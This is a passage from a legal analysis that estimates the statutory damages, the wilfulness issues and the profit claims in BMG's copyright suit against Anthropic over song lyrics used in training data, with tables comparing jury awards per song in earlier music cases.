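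BMG does not give registration dates in the body of its complaint, but late registration is unlikely to affect many of its songs. The owners of most older songs had decades to register them before Anthropic was founded in 2021. "What a Wonderful World", for example, dates from 1967. The risk is greatest for recent songs whose many writers took time to agree on their shares. If 49 of the 493 songs were registered too late, the maximum would fall from $73.95 million to $66.6 million.

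BMG's phrase "in whole or in part" allows for shared ownership, which makes the damages harder to estimate. The House report makes clear that several owners of one song aren't entitled to several awards, but the statute doesn't specify whether a company that owns a quarter of a song gets the whole award or a quarter of it. A jury might also award less if it learned that BMG owns only a small share. If BMG owned half of each song on average and received half of each award, its maximum would be about $37 million.

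The problem is more complicated when a song's owners sue separately. BMG names "Uptown Funk" in its complaint, and Hong lists it among the songs in Sony and Warner's suit. "Eye of the Tiger" is in both that suit and *Concord II*, according to IPWatchdog's *Music Publishers File New Piracy Suit Against Anthropic* (2026). Since the statute limits awards within "the action", two publishers in two actions could argue that each is owed an award for the same song. Anthropic would reply that Congress didn't intend owners to double their damages by filing separate lawsuits. The House report supports that view, but it discusses owners in the same suit. Lee could avoid the question by deciding the shares first or trying the overlapping songs together.

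### The torrenting claim alone

The press count of 493 does not show how many songs are in Exhibit B, the list for the torrenting claim, so the next table uses four possible numbers. One is 17, the number Exhibit B would contain if torrented songs made up the same proportion of BMG's lists as in *Concord II*.

| Songs in Exhibit B | Ordinary minimum | Ordinary maximum | Wilful maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
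| 17 | $12,750 | $510,000 | $2.55 million |
| 100 | $75,000 | $3 million | $15 million |
| 250 | $187,500 | $7.5 million | $37.5 million |
| 493 | $369,750 | $14.79 million | $73.95 million |

Only songs that BMG finds in torrented files would count, so the real total could be lower than the total for the full exhibit. It could be higher if BMG found more songs in Anthropic's files and added them.

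The torrenting claim is worth most to BMG if BMG loses its training claim, because Exhibit B would then be its main source of damages. If BMG wins both claims, the torrenting claim adds awards only for songs not already in Exhibit A. It could still increase the awards for songs in both exhibits, since BMG has much better evidence that the torrenting was wilful.

### Whether the infringement was wilful

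In the Ninth Circuit, a copyright owner proves wilfulness by showing that the infringer knew it was infringing, was reckless about the owner's rights, or deliberately avoided finding out, and carelessness isn't enough. In *Erickson Productions v. Kast* (2019), a jury had awarded $450,000 for three photographs on a company's website. The Ninth Circuit threw out the finding of wilfulness because the judge had told the jurors it was enough that the website's owner "should have known" about the infringement.

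That decision weakens part of BMG's case. BMG alleges that Anthropic "knew or should have known" that The Pile and Common Crawl contained BMG's songs, but only the claim that Anthropic knew would support an award above $30,000.

BMG has much stronger evidence about the pirate libraries. In the class certification order in *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that Anthropic's co-founder downloaded the books in Books3 "to avoid the trouble of paying for them". He also found that Anthropic kept pirated books after becoming less keen to train on them "for legal reasons". The messages in *Concord II*, in which people at Anthropic allegedly called LibGen "sketchy" and a "blatant violation of copyright", would be even more damaging if a jury believed they reflected the company's view.

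BMG stresses Amodei's remark about a "legal/practice/business slog". The remark is good evidence that Anthropic knew of a lawful way to get books and found it inconvenient. It is weaker evidence that Amodei thought the alternative was illegal, because someone can dislike negotiating with hundreds of publishers and also believe that no licence is necessary. BMG will want the jury to consider the remark together with the messages about LibGen, which make an innocent explanation harder to accept.

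Anthropic could argue that nobody there knew the libraries contained BMG's songs. I doubt this would help much, because the company took millions of books that it knew were pirated, and a jury could easily find that reckless towards whoever owned the rights to their contents.

Anthropic's better answer to the charge of wilfulness is that it honestly and reasonably believed the copying was fair use. In *Evergreen Safety Council v. RSA Network* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that such a belief defeats wilfulness even if the infringer continues after the owner complains. BMG's letter of December 2025 therefore doesn't by itself prove wilfulness.

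This defence is strong for training, because a belief is hard to call unreasonable when a federal judge, Alsup, reached the same conclusion. For the downloads, Anthropic can cite Chhabria, who excused Meta's. But both rulings came years after Anthropic torrented the books, so Anthropic would need evidence of what its employees believed in 2021 and 2022. If that evidence is advice from its lawyers, Anthropic may have to show it to BMG.

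A reasonable belief in fair use would also lower the ceiling only to $30,000 per work. Congress let such a belief cancel statutory damages for nonprofit schools, libraries and archives, and for public broadcasters, but not for companies.

A jury could find that the infringement was wilful for some songs but not others. If it awarded the maximum for wilful infringement for 100 torrented songs and the ordinary maximum for the other 393, BMG would receive $26.79 million.

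### What juries have awarded per song

Juries rarely award the maximum, even for deliberate infringement. Four music cases give some idea of what they do award, though only two of the awards survived:

| Case | Works | Jury's award per work | Outcome | Same rate for 493 songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BMG v. Cox* | 1,397 | About $17,900 | Overturned in 2018, then settled | $8.8 million |
| *Sony v. Cox* | 10,017 | About $99,800 | Amount overturned in 2024, and Cox won in 2026 | $49.2 million |
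| *Capitol v. Thomas-Rasset* | 24 | $9,250, then $80,000, then $62,500 | $9,250 restored in 2012 | $4.6 million |
| *Sony BMG v. Tenenbaum* | 30 | $22,500 | Upheld in 2013 | $11.1 million |

In the first case, a jury awarded BMG $25 million in 2015 because the internet provider Cox had let subscribers keep sharing BMG's songs. The appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had given the jury too loose a test of what Cox needed to know, and the two sides settled. In the second case, Sony and other music companies won a $1 billion verdict, but the Supreme Court's 2026 decision removed the basis for it. Neither award is a reliable precedent. However, both were overturned for reasons that concerned Cox's responsibility for its customers, while BMG accuses Anthropic of copying the songs itself.

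The other two defendants were individuals who had shared music online. Jammie Thomas-Rasset went through three trials over the same 24 songs, and the juries awarded between $9,250 and $80,000 per song. The judge twice cut the award to $2,250 per song, but the appeals court restored the first jury's award. In Joel Tenenbaum's case, a judge also cut the award to $2,250 per song, but the appeals court eventually upheld the jury's award of $22,500 per song.

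Anthropic will probably stress that both juries found wilful infringement, yet the awards that survived were below $30,000 per work, the maximum when infringement isn't wilful. BMG can reply that a student sharing songs for free deserves more sympathy than a company that took millions of books to build a product. That seems right, and it makes $9,250 look low for a song that Anthropic wilfully torrented. But Thomas-Rasset and Tenenbaum made songs available to strangers, and BMG has yet to show that Anthropic uploaded any particular songbook.

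The Constitution also limits statutory damages, but only loosely. In a 1919 case, the Supreme Court upheld penalties of $75 against a railway that had overcharged passengers by 66 cents, and said that a penalty is unconstitutional only if it is wholly out of proportion to the offence. The appeals courts applied that test to the awards in Thomas-Rasset and Tenenbaum and upheld both. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that the total can also be excessive when a company commits a vast number of small violations. That case involved automated phone calls that led to a $925 million verdict. BMG's claim covers only 493 songs, so Anthropic would have more trouble making that argument against BMG than against the publishers in *Concord II*.

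### Actual damages and profits

BMG can wait until just before final judgment to choose between statutory damages and its actual losses plus Anthropic's profits. It will almost certainly choose statutory damages wherever it can.

BMG's lost royalties on one pirated songbook are tiny, and the rulings by Alsup and Chhabria make it hard to claim lost licence fees for training.

To recover Anthropic's profits, BMG would have to do more than show the jury the company's $14 billion in revenue. Under the U.S. Code, a copyright owner has to prove only the infringer's gross revenue, and the infringer then has to prove its expenses and how much of the profit came from other sources. But in *Polar Bear Productions v. Timex* (2004), the Ninth Circuit required the owner to connect the revenue to the infringement first.

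As a rough calculation, if the 493 lyrics average 300 words, they total about 148,000. If Claude's training data contained a trillion words, and each word contributed equally to the $14 billion, the lyrics' share would be about $2,000. BMG would object that hit songs are more valuable than ordinary web text and may appear in the data many times. Even if the share were a thousand times larger, it would be only about $2 million before Anthropic deducted its expenses.

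Actual damages are therefore mainly useful for songs that BMG or its songwriters registered too late. For the rest, BMG's legal costs may matter more than its losses. A judge can order the loser to pay the winner's reasonable legal fees. The lawyers' work in *Bartz* was worth about $27 million at their normal rates, nearly twice the ordinary maximum for all 493 songs. If a jury awarded only $750 per song, or $369,750 in total, BMG would probably spend more on lawyers than it won unless Lee ordered Anthropic to pay its fees.
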